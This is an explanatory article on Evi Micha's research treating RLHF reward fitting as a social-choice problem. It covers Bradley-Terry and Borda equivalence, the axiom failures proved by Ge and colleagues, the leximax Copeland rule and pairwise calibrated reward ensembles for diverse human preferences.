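# Evi Micha on pluralistic alignment and combining diverse human preferences

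## Why does Evi Micha treat human feedback as a vote?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a numerical score to those comparisons, then adjust the model to give answers that score well. Annotators often disagree, but developers fit one score and train one model. Evi Micha, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), argues that fitting the score is therefore a collective decision, much like counting ballots, and should meet the standards people use for voting rules.

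Micha completed a doctorate at the University of Toronto in 2023, held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard and joined USC in August 2024. Micha works in computational social choice, the study of algorithms that turn many people's preferences into one decision. Much of Micha's other work is on literal voting and representation, including electing committees by approval ballot and selecting citizens' assemblies by lot. Micha places those assemblies and RLHF in the same line of research.

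### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts from a language model that can already write fluent text. The model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator marks the better one without having to define a good response. In their survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that people can recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it.

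Developers then fit a reward model, a function *r* that gives every response a number. To connect numbers with choices they usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response *a* to response *b* is

$$\Pr[a \succ b] = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

Only the gap between the two rewards matters here. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance for each response, a lead of one unit means about 73%, and a lead of two units about 88%. The fitting method is maximum likelihood: developers look for the rewards under which the comparisons they actually collected would have been most probable. In practice they minimise a sum with one term for each comparison,

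$$\sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

where *y⁺* is the response the annotator chose and *y⁻* the one the annotator rejected. A term is small when the chosen response has a comfortable lead and large when the rewards put the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin.

The last step changes the language model itself. Developers train it to produce responses with high rewards, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with:

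$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here π is the new model, π_base the old one, *x* a prompt and *y* a response. KL is a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how strongly training pushes towards higher reward. If the optimisation is perfect, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power β*r*, so small differences in reward can have large effects. With β at 10, if one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 20.

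### Noise around one truth, or real disagreement

The Bradley-Terry model is a random utility model. On the usual interpretation, each response has a true worth that is the same for everyone, and each comparison is an imperfect measurement of it. If six out of ten annotators prefer *a*, then *a* is probably a little better and the other four misjudged it. This describes some questions well. For example, annotators who compare two worked solutions to an algebra problem are all trying to detect the same thing, and some will make mistakes.

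Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, a short summary for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, objects that alignment often doesn't fit this picture, because people can have "legitimate differences of opinion rooted in different values or priorities". Suppose the ten annotators are comparing two answers about assisted dying. The four in the minority need not have misread anything, and a hundred thousand more comparisons would not change their minds. There may be no shared true reward to estimate. If so, maximum likelihood is settling a dispute rather than measuring something, because the number it returns still determines whose preference the model will follow.

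Developers seem to use the Bradley-Terry formula because it trains well, and they need not believe in the shared truth. But even if the formula is not a theory of how people choose, it is still part of a procedure that turns conflicting preferences into a ranking, which is what a voting rule does. Micha writes that the approach of social choice theory "may be more suitable" when preferences are truly heterogeneous, which leaves the statistical reading in place where annotators differ only by mistake.

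Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, evaluates rules by axioms, which are properties that a good rule should have for every possible set of preferences. Micha relies on two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers *a* to *b*, the collective ranking puts *a* above *b*. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some achievable ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of options, the rule returns that ranking.

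Axioms are needed because reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. If each option earns two points for a first place and one for a second, C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. If the option with the fewest first places is eliminated and its supporters' votes pass to their next choice, A wins. A third method, ranked pairs, compares the options two at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle, so the method discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

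A designer also cannot avoid the choice by finding a rule with every attractive property. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can always produce a consistent ranking, respect unanimous preferences and rank any two options based only on how people compare those two. Every other rule lacks at least one of these properties, and axioms let a designer specify which.

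### The voting rule inside the fit

The comparison with voting is exact, at least in an idealised case. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that Bradley-Terry fitting ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count, the points system under which C won above. Giving an option one point each time a person prefers it to a rival produces the same Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues trace the central identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

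Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, show what the result can mean when five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red scores 7 points, five for beating green in every ranking and two for beating blue. Blue scores 6 by beating both other colours in three rankings, and green scores 2 by beating blue in two. Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first.

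Bradley-Terry fitting gives the same order because, at the best fit, each option's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. If the two differed, a small change to the option's reward would improve the fit. An option with a higher reward always has a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the options in the same order as the real averages, which are the Borda scores divided by a constant.

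Solving these conditions for the five people gives rewards of roughly 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Share of people who prefer the colour named first | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |

The model matches the average for each colour exactly but gets every pair wrong, and for red against blue it even picks the wrong winner. As a statistical estimate, the fit implies that red is truly a bit better than blue and that three people happened to err, whereas as an election result it means that the Borda count overruled a majority. The numbers are the same under both interpretations, so Micha's question about values cannot be answered from the fitting procedure alone.

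Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider red a bad outcome and want a method that returns the majority's favourite whenever there is one. But someone who values compromise could reasonably prefer red, since nobody in the example ranks it last and two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, and they report the standard complaint that it can reward bland answers over distinctive ones. It is a respectable rule despite that drawback. The example shows that RLHF contains a contestable choice, which the developers probably never thought of as a choice, but it doesn't show that RLHF is broken.

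How developers clean their data can reverse that choice. Many collect several labels for each pair, keep the majority's verdict and discard the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that doing this before fitting the model replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Blue wins both of its contests, so it now comes first.

The Borda count also does not account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users say whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. If most users come from well-off families, most comparisons go against the grant information, and the reward model gives it a lower score. Leaving it out saves the majority a slight annoyance but may leave poorer students without a way to pay for college, so choosing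 the option with the higher average benefit would keep the information in. A better fitting method cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons do not always determine which option has the higher average benefit, because a comparison records which option a person prefers but not how strongly.

They also tested real reward models, using a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which annotators labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They checked how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The model trained on the helpfulness labels alone scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time. The figure was 3.7% with the harmlessness labels alone and 25.1% with both. The two halves of the data behave rather like two blocs of voters, and the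 combined model's result is a compromise between them that nobody chose explicitly. This fits the theory, but it is weak evidence for the Borda count in particular, because many ways of mixing the data would produce an in-between figure.

The theorem needs strong assumptions. Siththaranjan and colleagues let each response have whatever reward fits best, and assume unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs. In practice, annotators see a tiny fraction of the possible pairs, and a reward model computes its scores from shared parameters, so raising one response's reward changes others too. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, the full paper behind Micha's summary, study rewards restricted by shared parameters and find that the fit can then lose even Pareto optimality, which the Borda count satisfies. Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig also doubt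 how directly results about elections carry over to training runs, because the two differ. The safest conclusion from the Borda result is that reward fitting always aggregates preferences somehow, and that under the theorem's assumptions it does so by a familiar voting rule, the Borda count.

### The wider case for social choice

Other researchers also turned to voting theory. Conitzer and eleven colleagues, not including Micha, wrote a 2024 position paper that grew out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Ge and colleagues, who worked on their paper from September 2023 to May 2024, count it among three position papers from the same period that support their approach conceptually but offer no technical results.

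Conitzer and colleagues also observe that RLHF assumes a true reward function that people's preferences reflect with some noise, and that when annotators are diverse, fitting that function becomes an opaque or flawed way of aggregating their preferences. But they look beyond reward fitting and ask whose feedback should count, what form it should take, how developers should combine it and what developers should do with the result.

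The position paper starts from everyone an AI system will affect when it considers whose feedback should count. Developers had mostly recruited annotators through crowdsourcing services such as Mechanical Turk. The paper suggests instead borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies, or letting people elect or appoint others to give feedback for them. This matters for Micha's argument too, because even an impeccable voting rule gives an unrepresentative answer if the annotators are unrepresentative, as the Pell Grant case shows. Axioms about aggregation can't be used to detect this problem.

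Feedback should take a form that is natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. Candidates include pairwise comparisons, ratings, full rankings and free-text comments that a language model could translate into preferences.

Their main technical proposal is to make the aggregation step explicit. In one version, a small jury ranks the responses to each prompt, developers merge the rankings with a voting rule they have openly chosen, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, developers train a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, use it to simulate a representative population, and combine the simulated ratings. They could also hold such a simulated vote each time a user asks a question, without any reinforcement learning. These remain sketches in the paper, and the versions with simulated people depend heavily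 on how well a model can predict the views of groups that supplied little data.

Conitzer and colleagues say which properties of a voting rule seem to matter most, but not which rule developers should adopt. One of these properties is independence of clones. Two options are clones if everyone who ranks one of them above or below a third option ranks the other on the same side of it. Adding a clone should not change whether an unrelated option wins, but under the Borda count it can. This matters for chatbots because their responses often differ only in wording, so near-clones are common. The colour example shows the problem. All five people rank blue either above both red and green or below both, so red and green are clones. Blue beats red by three to two when green is left out, but red wins when green is included.

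They also worry about strategic feedback. Suppose an annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. If the developers average the ratings, an honest 3 yields 5, while an exaggerated 0 yields 4, which is closer to what the annotator wanted. If they take the median, the result is 6 either way, so exaggerating gains nothing. Micha's summary does not address incentives and takes the rankings as given.

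The largest difference in scope is whether the argument covers constitutions. In constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a language model uses it to judge responses, which replaces much of the annotators' work. Conitzer and colleagues argue that the voting problem remains, because somebody still has to decide who contributes to the list and how to merge conflicting suggestions. They also suggest treating each principle as a voter, with its own ranking of the responses, and combining the rankings by an explicit rule. Micha's 2025 summary deals only with comparisons. By 2026 Halpern and colleagues, including Micha, had extended the argument to constitutions, though only in a footnote.

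Micha's version of the argument is narrower, but it can be tested. Conitzer and colleagues recommend a body of theory and leave most of the choices open. Ge and colleagues ask whether one widely used fitting method satisfies a short list of axioms.

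## Do standard reward models meet basic voting standards?

In a 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Ge and colleagues prove that a common kind of reward model does not meet basic voting standards. Even with complete information about everyone's preferences, Bradley-Terry fitting can give a lower reward to a response that everyone prefers than to the alternative. The same is true of almost any method that fits rewards by minimising a penalty for disagreement. The paper also offers a replacement rule that avoids the problem.

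### Why some rankings are impossible

A reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it cannot simply store a number for each one. It computes the number from features of the response. Ge and colleagues assume the simplest version, in which each candidate *c* (a prompt together with a response) has *d* numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(c) = \theta_1 x_{c,1} + \theta_2 x_{c,2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{c,d}$$

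The weights θ are the same for every candidate. The last step of a typical reward model is a weighted sum of features that the rest of the network computes, so this assumption is less artificial than it looks. It amounts to freezing the rest of the network and fitting only that last step.

Each annotator is a voter with an unobserved list of weights and ranks the candidates by the rewards those weights produce. An aggregation rule takes these rankings and must return a ranking that some list of weights can produce. Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice.

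In ordinary voting theory any ranking can be the outcome, but many rankings are impossible under a linear reward model. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give a small example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, in which three candidates have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from the highest value to the lowest and a negative weight does the reverse, so four of the six possible rankings can never occur. Adding features makes more rankings achievable, but for any fixed number of features, the number of achievable rankings grows only like a power of the number of candidates *m*, while the total number of rankings is *m*!.

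Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, a set of talk slides, gives a less obvious case with three features. The candidates are A (20, 0, 0), B (0, 20, 0), C (0, 10, 10), D (0, 0, 1) and E (1, 0, 0). Suppose a ranking puts A over B over C, and also D over E:

| Preference | What it requires of the rewards | What follows for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20θ₁ > 20θ₂ | θ₁ > θ₂ |
| B over C | 20θ₂ > 10θ₂ + 10θ₃ | θ₂ > θ₃ |
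| D over E | θ₃ > θ₁ | θ₃ > θ₁ |

No three numbers satisfy all of these at once. Anyone in this model who ranks A over B over C must also rank E over D.

### The axioms in the linear setting

Pareto optimality carries over unchanged. Every standard voting method satisfies it in ordinary elections.

Pairwise majority consistency needs more care, because it applies only when the majority ranking, the one that agrees with the majority on every pair, is achievable. That ranking can be out of reach even though every voter's own ranking is achievable. Three voters and Micha's five candidates are enough to show this:

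| Voter | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 2, 1) | A, B, C, E, D |
| 2 | (1, 3, 2) | B, C, A, D, E |
| 3 | (5, 2, 6) | A, C, B, D, E |

Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, A to C, and D to E, and everyone prefers A, B and C to D and E. The majority ranking is therefore A, B, C, D, E, which the weights rule out. So pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement in this election, and a rule has to choose a ranking on some other basis.

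### Theorem 3.1

Ge and colleagues begin with rules that choose the weights by minimising a total loss,

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{a \succ b}\; \ell\big(r_\theta(b) - r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where *n* counts the voters who prefer *a* to *b*, and the loss function ℓ sets the penalty for each of them according to how far *b*'s reward exceeds *a*'s. Bradley-Terry fitting is the case ℓ(*x*) = ln(1 + *eˣ*).

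Theorem 3.1 applies to any loss function that can fall below its value at a tie (inf ℓ(*x*) < ℓ(0)) and is either strictly convex, or weakly convex and never decreasing. Every linear rule that minimises such a loss fails both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, meaning that for some candidates and voters it returns a ranking the axiom forbids. The condition about ties only excludes degenerate cases in which setting every weight to zero would be optimal and all candidates would tie. Convexity makes a loss easy to minimise, so engineers rarely give it up. The exponential and hinge losses, two other standard choices in machine learning, also meet the conditions.

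The proof uses one awkward election. Ge and colleagues treat all these losses together and do not compute fitted weights. The numbers below come from a separate calculation for the Bradley-Terry case, not from their paper.

The example starts with three candidates, *a* at (2, 1), *b* at (1, 1) and *c* at (0, 0). Two thirds of the voters have weights (1, 1), which give rewards of 3, 2 and 0, so they rank *a* over *b* over *c*. The other third have weights (−1, 0), which give rewards of −2, −1 and 0, so they rank the candidates in the opposite order. The voters therefore split two to one on every pair.

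Because the splits are equal, the best fit makes the gap in reward between *a* and *b* the same as the gap between *b* and *c*. If that gap is *u*, minimising the loss requires

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}} + \frac{1}{1+e^{-2u}} = \frac{4}{3}$$

which gives *u* of about 0.47. In terms of the weights, the gap between *a* and *b* is θ₁ and the gap between *b* and *c* is θ₁ + θ₂. These can be equal only if θ₂ is zero, so the fitted weights are about (0.47, 0). But two thirds of the voters like the second feature and the rest are indifferent to it. Nobody is against it, and the fitted model still gives it no weight at all.

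We can now add a near copy of *c*, called *c′*, at (−0.005, 0.01). Voters in the majority give it −0.005 + 0.01 = 0.005. Voters in the minority count the first feature negatively, so they also give it 0.005. Both groups give *c* zero, so everyone prefers *c′*. But the fitted weights give *c′* a reward of about −0.002, which puts it below *c*.

That calculation used weights from before *c′* entered the election, and adding it could correct them. The construction therefore also adds copies of *a* and *b*, each shifted by −0.005 in the first feature. Each original comparison now appears in four nearly identical versions, and comparing a candidate with its own copy adds almost the same loss whatever the weights are. Refitting to all six candidates moves the weights only to about (0.46, 0.01), and *c′* still receives about −0.002. This violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.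 The second fails because weights (1, 1) would produce the majority's ranking (*a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*), but the fitted weights do not.

The published proof contains a slip, which Nasipuri and colleagues describe as correctable. As printed, the proof places *c′* where voters with weights (1, 1) would prefer *c*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the copy must move further in the second feature than in the first, and simulates a corrected version with a 60% majority and noisy comparisons. The share of runs in which Bradley-Terry fitting violated each axiom rose to 100% as the number of comparisons per pair grew, so the failure is not a sampling error that more data would fix.

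The failure is small in this example, however. With β at 10 (the strength of optimisation in the earlier illustration), a lead of 0.002 would change the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by about 2%. If *c′* is far from *c*, at (−0.5, 1), the unanimous comparison influences the fit enough to put the pair in the right order. The theorem establishes that Bradley-Terry fitting comes with no guarantee, but it does not show that large violations are common. Later work tests how far the failure extends to richer reward models and other data.

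### How a unanimous preference gets lost

Bradley-Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality when each candidate can have whatever reward fits best. Ge and colleagues credit this result to an earlier paper by Noothigattu and colleagues, and it agrees with the finding that the unrestricted fit ranks candidates in the same order as the Borda count. If everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, then *c′* also does at least as well as *c* against every other candidate. If the fitted rewards ranked *c* above *c′*, swapping the two rewards would therefore fit the data better, so the original rewards could not have been optimal.

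The linear model does not allow that swap, because the reward of *c′* changes only if a weight changes, which also alters the rewards of *a* and *b*. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, compare this to a limited budget. When voters disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, so disagreement keeps the weights small. Comparisons between candidates with very different features then have the most influence over how the fit uses those small weights. In the example, *a*, *b* and *c* differ by whole units while *c* and *c′* differ by about a hundredth, so the disputed pairs determine the weights almost entirely. Hollender and Kraiczy also show that four candidates are enough for a violation. With only *a*, *b* and *c*, no violation is possible, because two weights can produce any reward gaps among three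 candidates that do not lie on a line.

The failure of pairwise majority consistency is less surprising, since in the earlier colour example Bradley-Terry fitting overruled a majority even with unrestricted rewards.

### Counting only majorities

One possible fix is to penalise the weights only when they disagree with the majority on a pair, regardless of the majority's size. Theorem 3.6 shows that this achieves pairwise majority consistency for essentially any nondecreasing loss. If the majority ranking is achievable, multiplying the weights that produce it by ever larger numbers brings the total loss arbitrarily close to its minimum. Any other ranking disagrees with the majority on at least one pair, which adds at least ℓ(0) to the loss.

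But Pareto optimality still fails for every linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority, whether or not the rule minimises a loss (Theorem 3.7). The proof uses nine candidates, each described by four features. Eight have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and zeros elsewhere, and the ninth, *c\**, has 1/5 in every feature. A majority prefers *c\** to each of the others, but a linear rule can never rank it first. One of the other eight always has a reward equal to the largest absolute weight, while the reward of *c\** is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is always smaller.

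The rule must therefore rank some candidate above *c\**. For any such candidate, Ge and colleagues construct five voters who produce the same majorities but all prefer *c\** to that candidate. For instance, if the rule ranks the candidate with a 1 in the first feature above *c\**, the five voters can have the candidates for the second, third, third, fourth and fourth features as their favourites, with *c\** second on every ballot. The majority directions are identical in all these elections, so a rule based on them will, in at least one, rank a candidate above *c\** even though every voter prefers *c\**.

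This matters for developers who keep only the majority's label for each pair. The resulting Copeland rule satisfies both axioms when rewards are unrestricted, but it no longer guarantees Pareto optimality when the reward model is linear.

### Leximax Copeland, one position at a time

The replacement rule is called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It uses each candidate's Copeland score (its number of majority wins) to fill the ranking from the top. For each position, it picks the highest-scoring remaining candidate that can go there, given the positions already filled and every unanimous preference.

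In the three-voter election above, the Copeland scores are 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for D and 0 for E. The unanimous preferences are for A, B and C over D and E.

1. A has the highest score. Some weights rank A first and respect the unanimous preferences (voter 1's do), so A takes first place.
2. B is next, and voter 1's weights again show that B can follow A.
3. C takes third place for the same reason.
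4. D has the higher score of the two that remain, but D over E is impossible once A, B and C are in that order. The rule moves on to E, which can take fourth place.
5. D comes last.

The result is A, B, C, E, D, which agrees with the majority on nine of the ten pairs. It ranks E above D, although a majority preferred D, because the rule starts from the top and reaches that pair last. This seems reasonable if the best responses matter most, though another rule could have gone against the majority on a different pair.

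Ge and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.3 that the rule has four properties. It satisfies Pareto optimality by construction, and it can always return a ranking because each voter's own ranking respects all the unanimous preferences. It satisfies pairwise majority consistency because an achievable majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking, so the rule returns it. A candidate that more than half of the voters rank first will come first (*majority consistency*), because it beats every rival and those voters' ballots show that first place is achievable. If a voter moves the winner further up, the winner still wins (*winner monotonicity*), since the change helps no rival.

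The rule lacks separability, which requires that if two groups of voters separately produce the same ranking, they also produce it when combined. In Ge and colleagues' example, *a* comes first in both groups, but *b* comes first when the groups vote together. The ordinary Copeland rule has the same defect.

To check whether a candidate can take a position, the rule solves a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. The program looks for weights under which each required preference holds by a margin of at least one. With *m* positions and at most *m* candidates to try for each, the number of programs grows with *m*². Five candidates need at most 15 programs, and a thousand could need about 500,000. Ge and colleagues describe the programs as relatively small, but Nasipuri and colleagues point out that each must include all the unanimous preferences. They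 also note that the rule returns nothing if no weights satisfy all those preferences together. Ge and colleagues exclude this by assuming that every voter's ranking is achievable, which nobody can check without complete rankings.

### What Ge and colleagues leave open

Other voting rules do not transfer easily either. The Kemeny rule returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements across all voters and pairs. Its linear version does the same, but considers only rankings that a linear reward function can produce. The loss is one for each disagreement and zero for each agreement, so it is not convex and Theorem 3.1 does not apply. Linear Kemeny satisfies pairwise majority consistency and separability, but it loses Pareto optimality.

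The counterexample has six voters and 20 candidates, divided into one pair and six groups of three. All six voters rank the pair in the usual order, and each reverses the usual order in a different group of three. Given the candidates' features, no achievable ranking has the usual order in all seven groups. Reversing the pair adds one disagreement per voter to the 18 already present in the other groups, for a total of 24. Reversing a group of three instead gives a total of 30, because five voters disagree with all three of its pairs and the other five groups contribute 15 more disagreements. Linear Kemeny therefore ranks the pair in the opposite order to all six voters. Adding Pareto optimality as a constraint fixes this, but the rule then no longer satisfies separability.

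Ge and colleagues say their results are theoretical, and they ran no experiments on language models. They present linear social choice as a framework for comparing methods and say their goal was not to "outperform" existing RLHF methods.

They also assume that every voter supplies a complete ranking, whereas real annotators compare only a few pairs. This strengthens the negative results, since Bradley-Terry fitting fails even with far more information than developers ever have. The replacement rule needs only the majority directions and the unanimous preferences, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating from samples. That should work better for majorities than for unanimity, since a preference that is unanimous in the sample may still have a dissenter outside it. Ge and colleagues also suggest inferring each voter's weights from a few comparisons and filling in the rest of the ranking.

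Developers may not need to know any particular voter's weights. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that two comparisons per voter are enough, in principle, to recover how weights are distributed across the whole population. One comparison per voter is enough to find the candidate with the highest total benefit, but not to measure how unequally that benefit is spread. These results also assume the linear model and don't test whether people's preferences fit it.

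## Can several reward models represent people who disagree?

Every rule discussed so far returns one ranking, so when people disagree, the result doesn't reflect some of their preferences. In an example from Micha's talk slides, two people rank A over B over C, and a third ranks B over A over C. Pairwise majority consistency requires the ranking A, B, C, which ignores the third person's preference for B over A. Micha then replaces the single reward model with two, one that ranks A over B over C with a weight of 2/3 and one that ranks B over A over C with a weight of 1/3.

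If a reward model is treated only as a ranking, it predicts that 100% of people prefer A when it puts A above B. The true share is two thirds, so the squared error is (1 − 2/3)², or 1/9. Putting B above A gives an error of 4/9. The two weighted models together predict exactly 2/3. Both put C last, as everyone does, so their combined predictions have no error on any pair.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Micha and three co-authors, including Halpern and Procaccia, turn this idea into a general method. They prove that a small set of reward models can match people's disagreements fairly closely, and they train sets of eight on real data. The results are encouraging, but they don't show that each model represents a recognisable point of view, and the baseline is easier to beat than it looks.

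### Matching the split on every pair

An *ensemble* is a list of reward functions r₁ to r_k with weights w₁ to w_k that add up to one. For a prompt *x* and two responses, it predicts that the share of people who prefer *y₁* is

$$q = w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_k v_k$$

Here v_j, the vote of model *j*, is 1 if that model gives *y₁* the higher reward and 0 otherwise, so each model casts its whole weight for one response, however small the lead. If *p\** is the true share of annotators who prefer *y₁*, the ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated when

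$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

The average is over prompts and pairs of responses from the language model before preference training. An ε of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of ten percentage points.

Pairwise calibration depends only on the share of votes for each response, not on who cast which vote. Other methods sort annotators into groups, by demographics or by similar preferences, and train a reward model for each group. Halpern and colleagues object that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that narrow groups may provide too little data.

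Because the data are anonymous, nobody can recover the real groups from those shares. If half of a population ranks A, B, C and the other half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits 50–50. The same happens if half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. But A is the favourite of half the first population and of nobody in the second. Infinitely many mixtures of preferences can produce the same shares, so Halpern and colleagues look for any calibrated ensemble and do not try to reconstruct the true one. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) likewise infers only a set of possible populations from pairwise data. *MoPLEx* (2026), which fits mixtures of ranking models, identifies a similar limit and offers an algorithm to overcome it.

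An ensemble can therefore match the population as a whole while misrepresenting every group in it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose a given answer. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts that 50% of people overall choose that answer.

### How many reward models it takes

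Theorem 1 shows that, for a single prompt with *m* possible responses, a perfectly calibrated ensemble needs at most *m*(*m* − 1)/2 + 1 reward models, which is 46 for ten responses. The theorem assumes that the designer knows every share exactly. Even then, no efficient algorithm can always find such an ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

Calibrated ensembles are hard to find because the shares have to be consistent with each other. If 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A, no mixture of rankings fits. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. With many responses, these constraints become too complicated to check efficiently. Halpern and colleagues show that a fast way to find calibrated ensembles could also be used to determine which tables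 of shares are possible, and so to solve the classic hard problem of ordering the points of a network so that as few arrows as possible point backwards.

Approximate calibration needs far fewer models. The proof of Theorem 2 picks *k* annotators at random and gives each one's reward function a weight of 1/*k*, like an opinion poll with *k* respondents. On a pair where the true share is *p*, the expected squared error is *p*(1 − *p*)/*k*, which is never more than 1/(4*k*). At least one selection must do as well as the average, so about 1/(4ε) reward models are enough for an error of ε, regardless of the population's size. Eight models can reach an error of 0.031, a typical gap of about 18 percentage points, and 25 can reach 0.01.

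This proof does not provide a practical method, because nobody observes an annotator's complete reward function. It also assumes that each annotator's preferences match some reward function of the chosen kind.

### Training on the votes developers usually discard

In practice, Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one model at a time. The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who chose each response, and each later model learns from the ensemble's remaining errors. For example, if 70% of annotators prefer A to B and the first model ranks A higher, the ensemble predicts that 100% prefer A, which is 30 points too high. That error pushes the second model towards ranking B higher. Weights of 0.7 on the first model and 0.3 on the second would then match the split. The procedure readjusts all the weights after adding each model. It is a heuristic and isn't guaranteed to reach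 the error that Theorem 2 allows.

They tested it on four public datasets in which several judges had assessed each pair:

| Dataset | Pairs | Judges | Average judges per pair | Average share siding with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | Crowdworkers and experts | 4 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | Ten reward models | 10 | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | Trained annotators | 3.5 | 74% |
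| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | Human labellers | 7.56 | 84% |

PersonalLLM, the largest dataset, contains no human judgements of these pairs, since each of its "annotators" is a reward model. The MultiPref figure is also oddly low, because four people voting at random would produce an average majority of 69%.

For each dataset, they trained eight reward models from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On prompts kept out of training, two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single deterministic reward model could achieve. The gains tapered off at around six models. This baseline is demanding in one respect, since it assumes a single model that sides with the majority on every unseen pair.

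The deterministic baseline is weak in another respect: it can only predict 0% or 100%, so it makes large errors on close pairs. The following comparison with a guess of 50% every time is not in the paper. If a share *p* sides with the majority, the deterministic error is (1 − *p*)² and the guess's error is (*p* − 1/2)², which is lower by 0.75 − *p*. The guess therefore has the lower average error whenever the average majority is below 75%, as in MultiPref and, narrowly, HelpSteer2. Two equally weighted reward models that disagree about everything would make this same guess while containing no information about what people want. On PersonalLLM, the guess's average error is only about 0.01 higher than the baseline's. Reddit TL;DR, the smallest dataset, is the only one where beating the baseline clearly requires some knowledge of people's preferences.

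A single probabilistic model would have been a better comparison. In the opening example, a single Bradley-Terry model that scores A 0.69 above B predicts a two-thirds share for A. Halpern and colleagues discuss training a model on vote shares in an appendix, but report no result for a single probabilistic model. Other candidates include reward models that predict a mean and a variance, and those that predict probabilities for score categories, which *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lists alongside ensembles.

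Several reward models can still fit preferences that one cannot. In the earlier colour example, where Bradley-Terry fitting missed every pair by about 18 percentage points, two rankings with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 match all three pairs exactly. Training a language model on a reward model can also make the minority's answer almost disappear, even when the reward model predicted its share correctly. With β at 10, a reward lead of 0.69 multiplies A's odds against B by about 1,000.

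Weak optimisation is instead a problem for the ensemble. Suppose each model in the opening example scores its higher-ranked response only 0.1 above the other. With β still at 10 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, one trained model chooses A over B 73% of the time and the other 27%. Weighted together, they choose A 58% of the time, not 67%. Halpern and colleagues recognise that their definition best describes strong optimisation, and chose it partly because it is easier to analyse.

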